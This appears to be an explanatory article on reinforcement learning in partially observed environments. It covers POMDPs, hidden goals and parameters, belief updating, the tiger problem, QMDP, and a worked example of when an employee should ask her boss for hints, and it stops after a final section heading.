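# Reinforcement learning under partial observation: how agents infer hidden goals and unknown environment parameters

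## How does a partially observed environment differ from a fully specified one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent might play a game, steer a robot or carry out office tasks on a computer. Its surroundings, meaning everything it cannot change at will, are called the environment. When the agent takes an action, the environment changes and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward.

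Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that the agent sees everything relevant to its next decision. In a partially observed environment, some of that information is hidden. A delivery robot cannot see around the corner, does not know in advance how slippery the floor is, and may not know which of two colleagues should get the parcel. It has to infer these things from what it sees, the results of its actions, and sometimes the answers to its questions.

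*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), a widely used textbook, divides the interaction between agent and environment into numbered steps. At each step the agent receives the environment's state, a description of its current condition, and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward and a new state. The interaction often divides naturally into separate runs called episodes, such as games or trips through a maze. When an episode ends, the environment resets, and the next episode begins independently of how the last one went. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it has seen so far, and learning consists of improving that rule.

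In this scheme, only the reward defines the agent's goal, so an agent that does not know the reward does not know its goal. The textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses chess as one example, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. If the designer also rewarded captures, the program might take pieces but lose the game.

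### The fully observed case

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice in which the agent sees the full current state, and that state is all it needs to predict what follows. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it as a tuple, or ordered list, of four parts (S, A, T, R):

- S is the set of states. In chess these are the possible positions.
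- A is the set of actions, here the legal moves.
- T is the transition function. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the environment ends up in state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s.
- R is the reward function. R(s, a) is the reward the agent can expect at once for taking action a in state s.

For a program that plays White, T includes Black's reply because the opponent is part of the environment. This works as long as Black chooses moves by a fixed rule, which may involve chance. Most versions add a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

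A state is Markov if, given that state and the current action, earlier states and actions add nothing to the prediction of the next state and reward. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state. A photograph of a chessboard almost meets it, but does not show whose turn it is, whether a king has already moved and so lost the right to castle, or whether the same position has occurred twice before, in which case a third occurrence allows a draw. Once the description includes such facts, how the players reached the position no longer matters.

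An agent in an MDP therefore does not need memory to act optimally. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2021) notes that every MDP has at least one optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Similarly, a strong player can take over a game halfway through and lose nothing by having missed the opening.

Chess is also fully specified if the opponent's policy is known, because the agent sees the state and knows T and R. In principle, the agent can then calculate the best policy, though the calculation may be far too long to carry out. However, an agent can see the state without knowing the rules, or the reverse.

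### Adding observations

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the state and receives only observations that depend on it. Kaelbling and colleagues keep the four parts of the MDP and add a set of possible observations, Ω, and an observation function, O. O(s′, a, o) is the probability that the agent observes o after taking action a and landing in state s′. Rewards and transitions still depend on the true state.

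An agent can have a complete model of its environment and still not know its current state. For example, a robot in a large office building may have a map of the corridors but not know where it is on the map. It can't be sure of its position because its wheels sometimes overshoot and it sometimes mistakes a T-junction for an L-junction.

*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) distinguishes two ways an observation can fail to identify the state. The sensor may be noisy, so that one state produces different readings at different times, or it may cover only part of the environment, so that several states produce the same reading. The observation function can represent both. In an environment with two states and two observations, a sensor that is right 80% of the time gives the matching observation a probability of 0.8 in each state and the other one 0.2. If both states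 give the first observation with probability 1, the state is completely hidden. If each state always produces its own distinct observation, the POMDP is an MDP.

When several states look alike, the latest observation is a poor guide to action. Spaan demonstrates this with a problem from a 1994 paper by Singh and colleagues, which can be pictured as two identical rooms side by side. The agent can move left or right. It gains 1 point each time it changes rooms and loses 1 each time it walks into a wall. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

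An agent that could see which room it was in would change rooms at every step, for a total discounted reward of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the rooms look identical, an agent that chooses deterministically from its current observation alone must take the same action every time. At best its first move succeeds and it then walks into the same wall forever, for a total of 1 − 9 = −8. Tossing a coin at every step is better and averages 0. But an agent that remembers its last action can alternate between left and right. Even if its first move hits a wall, every later move succeeds, for a total of −1 + 9 = 8.

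In that example the agent needs to remember only one action, but often it needs to remember more. Spaan also describes a robot in a circular corridor with three identical, unevenly spaced doors. When the robot first detects a door, it could be at any of the three. After it moves forward about four places and detects a door again, it can tell fairly well where it is from the spacing of the doors. The second reading is identical to the first, so it is informative only when combined with the first reading and the move between them. Murphy similarly notes that an image of a door could come from many places, each of which may require a different action.

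In general, a policy in a POMDP is therefore a function of the history, the sequence of observations and actions so far, which grows with every step. An agent that knows the model can replace the history with a belief state, the probability distribution over the hidden state given the history, without losing any information it needs for its decisions. Either way, the agent needs memory, and *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as a reason planning takes more computation in a POMDP than in an MDP.

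### Origins of the model

The POMDP is much older than its use in artificial intelligence. The Swedish control theorist Karl Johan Åström wrote about the problem in a 1964 report for IBM's Nordic Laboratory, *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information*. Later authors usually credit the journal article he published in 1965 under nearly the same title.

In the 1970s, partially observed environments were studied mainly in operations research, the mathematical study of how to run factories, transport and similar systems. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) uses machine maintenance as an example. The hidden state is the machine's internal condition, and the operator sees only outputs that are probabilistically related to it. An inspection would reveal the state, but in problems of this type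 it means stopping the machine, which costs money. The paper's method applies when a limited number of decisions remain. Sondik's follow-up, *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* (1978), covers processes that continue indefinitely.

The model moved from operations research into AI in the 1990s. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994), in the Brown University technical report *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, argued that it gave a formal basis for planning problems that AI researchers already cared about. They also found the existing algorithms very inefficient and offered a faster one. They published a fuller article in 1998, and Murphy and Spaan both cite this later article when they introduce the model.

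### Three kinds of hidden quantity

The definition of a POMDP does not restrict what the hidden state may contain. Ni and colleagues sort research on such problems by whether the hidden part affects the dynamics (how the environment responds to actions), whether it affects the reward, and whether it changes within an episode. These criteria suggest a simple division of hidden information into changing states, fixed rules and fixed goals.

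An object behind a closed door is part of a changing state. Someone may move it while the door is shut, so an agent that looked a minute ago may now be wrong about where it is. Work labeled POMDP has mostly dealt with cases like this, such as objects that block the view or cameras that drop frames.

A hidden parameter is a quantity that stays fixed within an episode, differs between episodes and is not shown to the agent. The friction of a floor is one example. It affects how a robot moves when it pushes off or brakes, and it stays the same for as long as the robot is on that floor. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) gives the everyday examples of a bat of unknown weight or length, a cup holding an unknown amount of liquid, and an unfamiliar car with its own handling.

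A boss's wishes are also a hidden parameter, but they determine the reward, so they are a hidden goal. The employee may know what each action will lead to and still not know which result the boss wants. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris excluded this case by keeping the reward the same in every episode. More recent definitions include it. In *Ada-Diffuser* (2026), for instance, the hidden parameter may change both the dynamics and the reward.

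An environment with hidden parameters can be modeled as an ordinary POMDP. In *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019) write the full state as a pair (x, w), where x is the visible situation and w is the task, meaning the particular rules and reward in force. The task is drawn at random at the start of the episode and stays fixed throughout, and the agent observes x but never w. This POMDP is easier than most because evidence about w does not go out of date. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris add that once w is known, the problem is just an MDP.

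Real cases do not always fit these distinctions. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), a study of agents that work with unfamiliar partners, uses the term "hidden parameter" for something that may change during an episode. A boss's goal can also change. Treating a goal as fixed is therefore an approximation, and its accuracy depends on the episode's length.

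A new employee faces every kind of hidden quantity. In her first week, she does not know whether her boss is currently free, how the approval process works, or what the boss cares about, such as whether drafts should be quick or finished and how often to send updates, if at all. Her instructions are incomplete, but she also has the boss's reactions to her work, and she can ask questions, which takes up the boss's time. Her episode is the whole period in which she works for this boss, and her policy is the rule that determines what she does next from everything she has seen during that period.

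### Unknown but constant, or hidden and varying

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent also starts without the transition and reward functions and has to learn from experience. It may therefore seem that every learning agent already faces hidden rules and a hidden goal.

Partially observed and fully specified environments differ in what stays the same between episodes. In the usual set-up, as Ni and colleagues describe it, researchers train and test the agent on the same task. Suppose a robot practises for a month on a single warehouse floor. At first it brakes too late and skids. But what it learns in early episodes still holds in later ones, and by the end of the month its policy suits that floor. The robot may hold no estimate of the friction, and it does not need one, because the right braking distance has become part of the policy.

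Now suppose the robot starts each day on a different floor without being told which. Practice on earlier floors can teach it how much floors vary and which early signs indicate a slippery one, but not what today's floor is like. The robot has to find that out today, perhaps by braking once at low speed, and then act on the result. Its policy must therefore respond to the history of the current episode, which a policy for a single known floor need not do.

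Meta-reinforcement learning, which means training an agent on many related tasks so that it learns to adapt quickly to a new one, is designed for this second situation. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that starts at the centre of a circle and has to reach a goal somewhere on the rim. An agent that has trained on many goal positions can find a new one within a handful of attempts, while a standard algorithm starting from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of interactions to learn a single position. The standard algorithm would need to do this only once if the goal were fixed, but would have to repeat it each time the goal moved.

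A parameter that varies between tasks is hidden only if the agent cannot observe it. If the robot could read each floor's friction from a label, it would face many tasks but no partial observation, and Ni and colleagues class such problems as MDPs. Inferring a hidden parameter helps an agent only when different values call for different actions. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris tested their method on the classic problem of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and varied the pole's mass and length. The best policy stayed the same despite the change in physics, since the cart should move left whenever the pole falls left.

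The boundary also depends on what counts as one episode. In the survey by Beck and colleagues, a robot cook has to learn where each new kitchen keeps its pots and spices. It may prepare dozens of meals there, and each meal looks like a separate episode, but the layout stays the same throughout. Beck and colleagues call the whole stay a trial and treat it as one long episode of a POMDP. For an agent that gets only one trial, "unknown but constant" and "hidden and varying" are equivalent, because it has no earlier trials in which to learn from its mistakes.

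An agent needs evidence about a hidden goal to infer it. In the formal set-up that Beck and colleagues describe, the agent observes its reward after every step, so it can soon tell from the rewards if its guess is wrong. A new employee gets no such reward signal and has to judge how well she is doing from remarks, corrections and silences, any of which could mean more than one thing.

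## Why are most real environments partially observed?

Chess is almost fully observed because people designed it that way. There are four arguments that few real environments are fully observed, and each applies to a different range of cases.

### Limited and delayed sensors

*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo et al., 2025) lists eight common forms of partial observability, most of which concern sensing. Readings may be noisy, or one object may block the view of another. Things may move out of sight, so the agent has to keep track of them. The agent may not know its own position, or it may see where its joints are but not how fast they are moving.

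Delay makes an environment partially observed even when the sensor is perfect. If a robot's camera image arrives half a second late, it shows the robot's earlier position. To estimate its current position, the robot has to remember the commands it has sent since the camera took the picture.

Every agent that senses the physical world misses some information, but that information may not matter for its task. Tao and colleagues note that agents without memory balance a pole well even when their sensor readings contain random noise. Engineers can often add a sensor or build the missing quantity into the agent's input by hand. A program that works entirely inside other software may have exact and immediate access to everything it needs.

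### Other people's intentions

Two drivers who reach a junction together can see each other's cars perfectly and still not know who will go first, because neither can see what the other intends. Better cameras would help only indirectly, by picking up signs of intent such as a car slowing down. Tao and colleagues count an opponent's unknown policy as a form of partial observability, but exclude it from their benchmark because it is a large research field in itself.

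The argument applies to most settings with other people, but it has exceptions. If the other party always follows the same rule, the agent can learn that rule over many episodes. In some games, the agent does not need to know the rule. For example, a perfect chess player could secure the best result the position allows against any opponent. This second exception does not apply to an agent that assists someone, because that person's intention determines what counts as success. Users of AI assistants often do not state their intention at the start.

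### A world larger than the agent

Even an agent with perfect sensors and no other agents around it would have limited memory and computing power. Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed call their version of this point the big world hypothesis. A University of Edinburgh lecture quotes their 2024 statement that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Such an agent cannot represent the best policy, according to Amii (2023), a research institute that hosted an earlier talk by Javed.

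An agent that lacks the capacity to store every distinction has to treat some different situations as the same. It then has much the same problem as the agent in Spaan's two identical rooms, but the cause is its limited capacity rather than its sensors.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) gives a reason to expect partial observation for any physical agent. It models the agent as part of an environment, and the environment simulates the agent. The environment must have more capacity than anything it contains, including the agent. In a typical artificial environment, by contrast, researchers can keep enlarging the agent while the environment stays the same size.

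However, a small agent may not lose anything it needs. A thermostat does its job even though it is much simpler than the house it heats. The Edinburgh lecture also cites a 2022 theorem by Dong and colleagues that bounds how far a learning algorithm with limited memory can fall short of the best unbounded agent. The bound depends on the agent's size and the environment's complexity. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes that such agents aim to keep their average error low over an endless run, under a fixed limit on capacity. Sutton and Javed conclude that an agent's approximations need constant updating. According to Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

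### Limited training

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) argues that even a fully observed task can become partially observed for an agent with limited training. Many environments are consistent with what the agent saw in training, and it cannot tell which one it faces.

An image-guessing game illustrates this. At the start of each episode, the agent receives a picture of an item of clothing and guesses its label. A correct guess earns 0 and ends the episode. A wrong guess earns −1, and the agent has to guess again from the same picture. Since the picture determines the label, the game is an MDP, and its best policy is to give the right label on the first guess, without using memory.

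A standard algorithm learns to give each training picture a single label. On a new picture, the label it chooses may be wrong. The agent's policy depends only on the picture, which doesn't change after a wrong guess, so the agent repeats the guess and loses another point each time.

Ghosh (2021), in *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, a blog post about the same work, imagines a picture that could show a T-shirt or a coat. Suppose the training data make "T-shirt" 80% likely and "coat" 20% likely, and there is no discounting. The agent could then use one of three strategies:

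- **Repeat the likelier label.** The agent is right at once 80% of the time. In the other 20% of cases it never finishes, and its losses grow without limit.
- **Use process of elimination.** It guesses "T-shirt" and, if that fails, "coat". It loses 0.2 points on average, and no other strategy does better.
- **Guess at random.** This is the best an agent without memory can do. Ghosh and colleagues show that it should choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of that label's likelihood. Here the ratio is √0.8 to √0.2, or 2 to 1, and the average loss is 0.8 points.

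Ghosh and colleagues also ran the game with real images. They trained an agent with DQN, an algorithm that estimates how much future reward each action will bring, and compared it with two altered versions. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other used process of elimination. All three did equally well on the training images, but the unaltered agent did worst on new ones.

The general model is called an epistemic POMDP because its uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible environments, and updates it on the training data D to get P(M | D). Each episode draws one environment M from this updated distribution. M is a hidden parameter because the agent sees the state within M but does not know which M it is in.

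If the prior is correct, a policy's expected reward in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected reward in the real test environment, given the training data. The best policy for new situations is therefore the best policy for the epistemic POMDP, and such a policy generally needs memory.

That policy may even include actions that would be a mistake in every environment the agent considers possible. Ghosh and colleagues describe a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can read a map of the zoo or peek through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time. In the training zoos it learns to read every map perfectly, so peeking is always the worse choice. In new zoos it will misread some maps, and if it reads fewer than 95% correctly, it should peek.

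The argument applies whenever an agent has to act in situations it did not meet in training, as most deployed agents do. It is weaker when the agent has more training data, and it does not apply when the same policy is best in every environment the agent considers possible. It also applies only if the agent gets feedback and can try again. If the agent gets only one guess per picture, it should choose the most likely label, as an ordinary image classifier does. Whether a task is partially observed in this sense therefore depends on the agent's training as well as on the environment.

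Ghosh and colleagues based an algorithm called LEEP on this idea. It trains four policies on different random samples of the training levels, penalises each for differing from the others, and combines them into one. They tested it on four video games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. After training on 200 levels per game, LEEP did better on new levels than PPO, a standard algorithm, in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about equally well in BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's performance on new levels fell during training and ended below that of its random starting policy, while LEEP's did not. The theory behind LEEP uses policies without memory, which can randomise among actions that might work but cannot remember which ones have already failed.

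This result dates from 2021, and later work has used the argument more than tested the method. Xiao (2026), in *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, takes it as a reason to give agents an explicit measure of their own uncertainty. In Xiao's small experiment, the agent receives noisy readings of a hidden label and can wait, for a small penalty, before guessing. An agent without memory averaged 0.909 points and one with memory averaged 0.924. The difference is small, probably because an agent without memory can wait for a clear reading.

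### When a few recent observations are enough

Few real environments are fully observed if we apply these arguments strictly, but partial observation doesn't always cause an agent much trouble. Researchers can rewrite any POMDP as a fully observed problem in which the belief state replaces the hidden state, though this gives the agent no new information.

A simpler fix is frame stacking, or giving the agent its last few observations together. A single frame of an Atari game may show where the ball is, but it takes a second frame to show which way the ball is moving. The 2015 version of DQN received the last four frames at each step, and researchers usually treat Atari games as fully observed when the agent receives them this way.

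Frame stacking works if the stacked frames contain all the relevant information. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) express this condition as a requirement that the reward depend only on a fixed number of recent steps. Only two of their ten games meet it: a version of Breakout with a disappearing ball and a skiing game with flickering obstacles. In the other eight, the agent may need information from any earlier point in the episode.

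A robot that sees only its position can work out its velocity from the last few readings, but a robot that sees only its velocity has to add up all its movements since the start to find its position. In the T-maze, a standard memory test, a signal at the start of a corridor shows the agent which way to turn at the end. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp, 2026) uses a corridor of length 75, so an agent that remembers only the last four frames loses the signal long before the turn. Similarly, an employee who remembers only her last few conversations will forget a preference that her boss mentioned once, in her first week.

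### How much memory helps

Benchmarks can measure how much hidden information lowers an agent's score, but not how many real environments hide something important, because benchmark designers choose tasks in which memory is likely to matter. Tao and colleagues, for example, include an environment in their benchmark, POBAX, only if agents that see more of the state score higher than agents that see less, with other factors roughly equal. They call such environments "memory improvable". POBAX includes mazes, robot control and a survival game. All three algorithms with memory that they tested beat an agent without memory but scored lower than one that received more information.

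A higher score with memory does not prove that hidden information was the problem. In some robot-control tasks outside the benchmark, Tao and colleagues found that agents with memory and a partial view beat agents with a full view and no memory. The memory network apparently learned the task better for other reasons.

Wang and colleagues control for this with pairs of games that have the same rules and differ only in how much the agent sees. In Battleship, for example, the full version shows all earlier hits and misses, while the partial version shows only the result at the cursor's current position. The table gives average scores, out of a maximum of 1, on the hard version of five games. The agent with memory uses the memory type that scored best overall of the seven Wang and colleagues tested.

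| Game | Full view, no memory | Partial view, no memory | Partial view, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Battleship | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Breakout | 0.69 | −0.32 | 0.43 |
| Navigator (finding a route) | 0.94 | −0.07 | 0.40 |
| Tetris | −0.57 | −0.57 | −0.98 |

In CartPole, hiding information cut the agent's score by two-thirds, and adding memory restored all of it. In Navigator, memory recovered less than half of the loss. In Tetris, where the agent already played badly, hiding information made no difference, and adding memory made the agent play worse.

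Memory can also hurt performance when the agent does not need it. Wang and colleagues found that every type of memory they tested lowered the average score across the fully observed games. Irrelevant past frames also affected the decisions of agents with memory. In CartPole, one corrupted frame could still change the agent's action 100 steps later.

How much memory helps depends on its design. Bhethanabhotla and colleagues tested new types of memory on POBAX tasks, including RockSample, in which a rover uses an unreliable sensor to decide which rocks are worth collecting. On the smaller of two RockSample maps, their best agent scored about twice as high as the standard agent with memory. They report even larger gains in the survival game, but those gains are harder to interpret because the team could not reproduce the original POBAX results there. Memory can also work well without being trained.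 In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) left the memory network at its random starting values, trained only the parts around it, and matched fully trained agents on a wide range of tasks.

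## How should an agent act on what it cannot see, and when should it ask?

If an agent knows how its environment works and only the state is hidden, it has an exact way to turn what it remembers into a decision. It keeps a belief state, revises it after every observation, and takes the action with the best expected outcome under that belief, which is sometimes to ask a question first.

### Updating the belief

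Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with four squares in a row. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical. The agent can move east or west. A move works with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into a wall stays where it is. At the start it is equally likely to be in square 1, 2 or 4. It then moves east and does not see the goal. The new belief takes three steps:

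1. **Predict.** For each square, the agent adds up the chances of having arrived there from every square it might have been in. This gives 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3 for squares 1 to 4.
2. **Weight.** It multiplies each number by the probability of the observation in that square. "No goal" has probability 0 in square 3 and 1 elsewhere, so square 3 drops out.
3. **Normalise.** The remaining numbers add up to 0.667. Dividing by that total gives a belief of 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45.

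If the agent moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief becomes 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. It is now fairly confident that it is at the eastern end, although it has seen only identical squares.

In the notation of the POMDP, the new belief b′ after action a and observation o is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum over s is the prediction, O is the weight, and the denominator is the total probability of the observation. For a fixed hidden parameter, such as a boss's unchanging wishes, the prediction step changes nothing, so the agent only needs to weight and normalise.

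### Why the belief can replace the history

The belief update needs only the old belief, the latest action and the latest observation, because the hidden state is Markov. Two agents with different histories but the same belief therefore face the same probabilities of future observations and rewards if they act the same way. Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief a sufficient statistic for the history.

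This is true only if the agent keeps the whole distribution over states. An agent that kept only the most likely state could not tell whether that state was nearly certain or just slightly more likely than the others, so it would not know when to stop and look for a landmark.

When an agent acts on a belief instead of the hidden state, the reward for an action is its average reward over the states the agent might be in, weighted by the probability the agent gives each state, r(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). Kaelbling and colleagues argue that this average is the true expected reward if the belief is computed from a correct model, so the agent isn't rewarded merely for believing that it is in a good state. If the model is wrong, the average may differ from the true expected reward.

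The value of a belief is the most reward the agent can expect from there on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a decision now in terms of the values of the situations that may follow:

V(b) = maxₐ [ r(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

For each action, the agent adds the expected immediate reward to the discounted average value of the beliefs that the action may lead to. A question usually has a negative immediate reward, so it is worth asking only if the beliefs it leads to are valuable enough. The equation has no separate category for information-gathering actions. As Kaelbling and colleagues point out, any action can both change the world and provide information. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions arrives later, and a robot that drives on may crash and learn that it was in a dead end.

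### A worked example: which report does the boss want?

Suppose a boss wants either a short report or a thorough one, and a new employee thinks both are equally likely. The right report gives a reward of +10 and the wrong one −20. She can ask for hints, each with a reward of −1 because it takes up the boss's time. Each hint is correct with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Rewards are not discounted.

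If she writes a report at once, she can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5. If she asks for one hint and follows it, she can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3.

To see whether she should ask again, suppose the first hint points to "thorough". The weights are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for thorough and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for short, so her belief in "thorough" rises to 0.8. A second hint for "thorough" makes the weights 0.64 and 0.04 and raises her belief to 16/17, or 0.941. If the second hint points to "short" instead, both weights are 0.16 and her belief returns to 0.5. Her belief therefore depends only on how many more hints she has had for one answer than for the other.

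The Bellman equation gives the best choice at each lead:

- **A lead of two.** Writing is worth (16 × 10 − 1 × 20) / 17 = 8.235. Asking again and then acting as well as possible is worth 7.775, so she should write.
- **A lead of one.** Writing is worth 4. The next hint agrees with the lead with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and otherwise cancels it. Asking is therefore worth −1 + 0.68 × 8.235 + 0.32 × 5.294 = 6.294, so she should ask.
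- **No lead.** Writing is worth −5. Asking costs 1 and always produces a lead of one, so it is worth 6.294 − 1 = 5.294, and she should ask.

The best policy is to ask until one answer leads by two. If we count hints in pairs, the two hints in a pair agree with probability 0.68 and otherwise cancel out, so she needs an average of 1/0.68 = 1.47 pairs, or 2.94 hints. The table compares this policy with others and shows what happens if the penalty for a wrong report is only 2.

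| Policy | Chance of the right report | Average hints | Net value if a mistake costs 20 | Net value if a mistake costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write at once | 0.5 | 0 | −5 | 4 |
| Ask once | 0.8 | 1 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Ask until one answer leads by two | 0.941 | 2.94 | 5.29 | 6.35 |
| Ask until one answer leads by three | 0.985 | 4.85 | 4.69 | 4.97 |

### What decides whether to ask

The table shows that she should ask more when the penalty for a mistake is larger. With a penalty of 20, she should keep asking until she is 94% sure. With a penalty of 2, one hint is best, even though she will then be wrong a fifth of the time.

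When she should stop asking also depends on the penalty for each hint. With the original stakes, a lead of two is best if the penalty is between about 0.68 and 2.18. If it is smaller, she should wait for a larger lead. If it is larger, she should ask only once, and above 9 she should not ask at all, because one hint raises the expected value of her report by 9, from −5 to 4.

Less reliable hints can justify either more questions or none. If hints were always right, one would be enough and she would net 9. If they were right only 65% of the time, she should still stop at a lead of two, but she would need 3.67 hints on average, choose correctly 78% of the time, and expect to lose 0.41. Below about 53%, a hint that costs 1 is not worth having. Independence also matters, because if the boss's second hint repeated whatever was misleading about the first, it would add nothing, and she could do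 no better than 3.

An agent should also value questions together rather than one at a time. After the first hint, one more hint is worth nothing by itself, because if it agrees, the employee writes the report she would have written anyway, and if it disagrees, she is back at 50–50, where both reports look equally good. The second hint is worth asking for only because she can ask for a third if the first two disagree. An employee who valued each hint separately would stop after one and net 3 instead of 5.29.

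*Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026) defines the value of information as the value of planning with observations minus the value of planning without them. For the employee this is 5.29 − (−5) = 10.29, after subtracting the reward she gives up to get the hints. It falls to 2.6 if the penalty for a mistake is only 2. The value of information is never negative, because an agent can always ignore what it observes, but an agent can give up more reward to get information than it gains from using it.

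Information has value only if it might change what the agent does, so reducing uncertainty is not a good goal in itself. The employee could remove plenty of uncertainty by asking about the boss's favourite holiday without learning anything useful. Laouar and colleagues tested a planner that gives actions a bonus based on the entropy, or unpredictability, of their observations. It scored lowest of the planners they compared on each of three test problems, and they suggest it pursued observations irrelevant to the reward.

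### The tiger problem

The report's example is based on the tiger problem, a textbook case that Kaelbling and colleagues use to explain what good policies look like. An agent stands in front of two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the reward door earns 10, and opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and correctly indicates the tiger's side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a randomly chosen door.

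At a belief of 0.5, opening either door has an expected reward of (10 − 100)/2 = −45. Hearing the tiger once raises the belief to 0.85, but opening the other door would still lose 6.5 on average. Hearing it again on the same side raises the belief to 0.97, and opening the other door then gains about 6.7 on average. The best long-run policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. If listening is only 65% accurate, the required lead grows to five, or a belief of about 0.96. In the report example, the same drop in accuracy left the required lead at two, because the penalty for a mistake there is much smaller relative to the penalty for a hint.

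The time remaining also affects the policy. With one step left, the agent should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. With two steps left, it should always listen first and leave opening a door to the last step, even if it is already certain. If it opened a door first, it would know nothing about the tiger's new position and would have to spend its last step listening.

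The best lead to wait for also depends on whether the game restarts. In a single round without discounting, waiting for a lead of three is better than waiting for a lead of two, with a net value of 5.16 against 3.99. But it takes longer, which delays the next reward when the game repeats. Waiting for a lead of two then yields more per step, 1.08 against 0.98.

The belief can take any value between 0 and 1, but an agent that starts at 0.5 can follow the best policy without calculating its belief, by counting how far one side is ahead. Kaelbling and colleagues call such a compact policy a plan graph and show how to extract one automatically from the solution of some POMDPs.

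### Agents that expect uncertainty to vanish

QMDP, a popular shortcut, avoids planning over beliefs. The agent first solves the problem as if it could see the state, which gives a value for each action in each state. It then averages those values over its current belief and takes the action with the highest average. According to the survey *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014), this amounts to assuming that all partial observability disappears after one step, and the resulting estimate is never lower than the belief's true value.

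In the report example, suppose the employee can also wait, which has a reward of 0 and tells her nothing. If she plans by QMDP, she assumes that she will know the boss's wishes at the next step whatever she does now. She values a hint at −1 + 10 = 9 and waiting at 0 + 10 = 10, so she waits. Her belief is the same at the next step, so she waits again, and this repeats forever.

Without the option to wait, the QMDP employee asks for hints, since asking is the only way to put off the decision. She asks for too many, because she writes only when she values writing above 9, which requires a lead of three. As a result, she nets 4.69 instead of 5.29. Murphy (2000), in *A Survey of POMDP Solution Techniques*, therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that QMDP agents never take information-gathering actions. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and Särkkä (2025), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization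 in Continuous POMDPs*, are more accurate in saying that information gathering becomes "incidental, rather than intentional".

They tested this with four learning algorithms, two of which rely on QMDP. All four tracked their beliefs in the same way, so any difference would come from how they learned to act. The QMDP methods had no particular disadvantage on two balancing tasks with hidden velocities, where the agent does not need to seek information. On two other tasks, where it does, the QMDP methods struggled, while the other two learned the movements needed to get that information. In the light-dark task, the agent has to reach a target but can locate itself accurately only in a lit area away from the target, so it must make a detour. In the other task, the agent can sense only the direction to the point it has to reach, so it must swerve from side to side to work out the distance.

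QMDP can still work well when the agent receives information without having to seek it. Murphy notes that GIB, the best computer bridge program in 2000, used a very similar method. It sampled deals of the hidden cards that fitted the play so far and solved each one as if all the cards were face up.

Looking further ahead reduces the error. Tan and Xu (2026), in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters*, plan over beliefs for a fixed number of steps and use QMDP only after that. They prove a bound on the resulting error that shrinks by a factor of γ, the discount factor, with each extra step. On a variant of the tiger problem with γ = 0.8, the error fell from 0.314 with no belief-planning steps to 0.022 with twelve. But the computation needed for the search grows quickly with depth, and their experiments with neural networks used no belief planning. They also acknowledge that shallow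 planning never gathers information in problems like light-dark, where the benefit of a detour comes many steps later.

### Planning in larger problems

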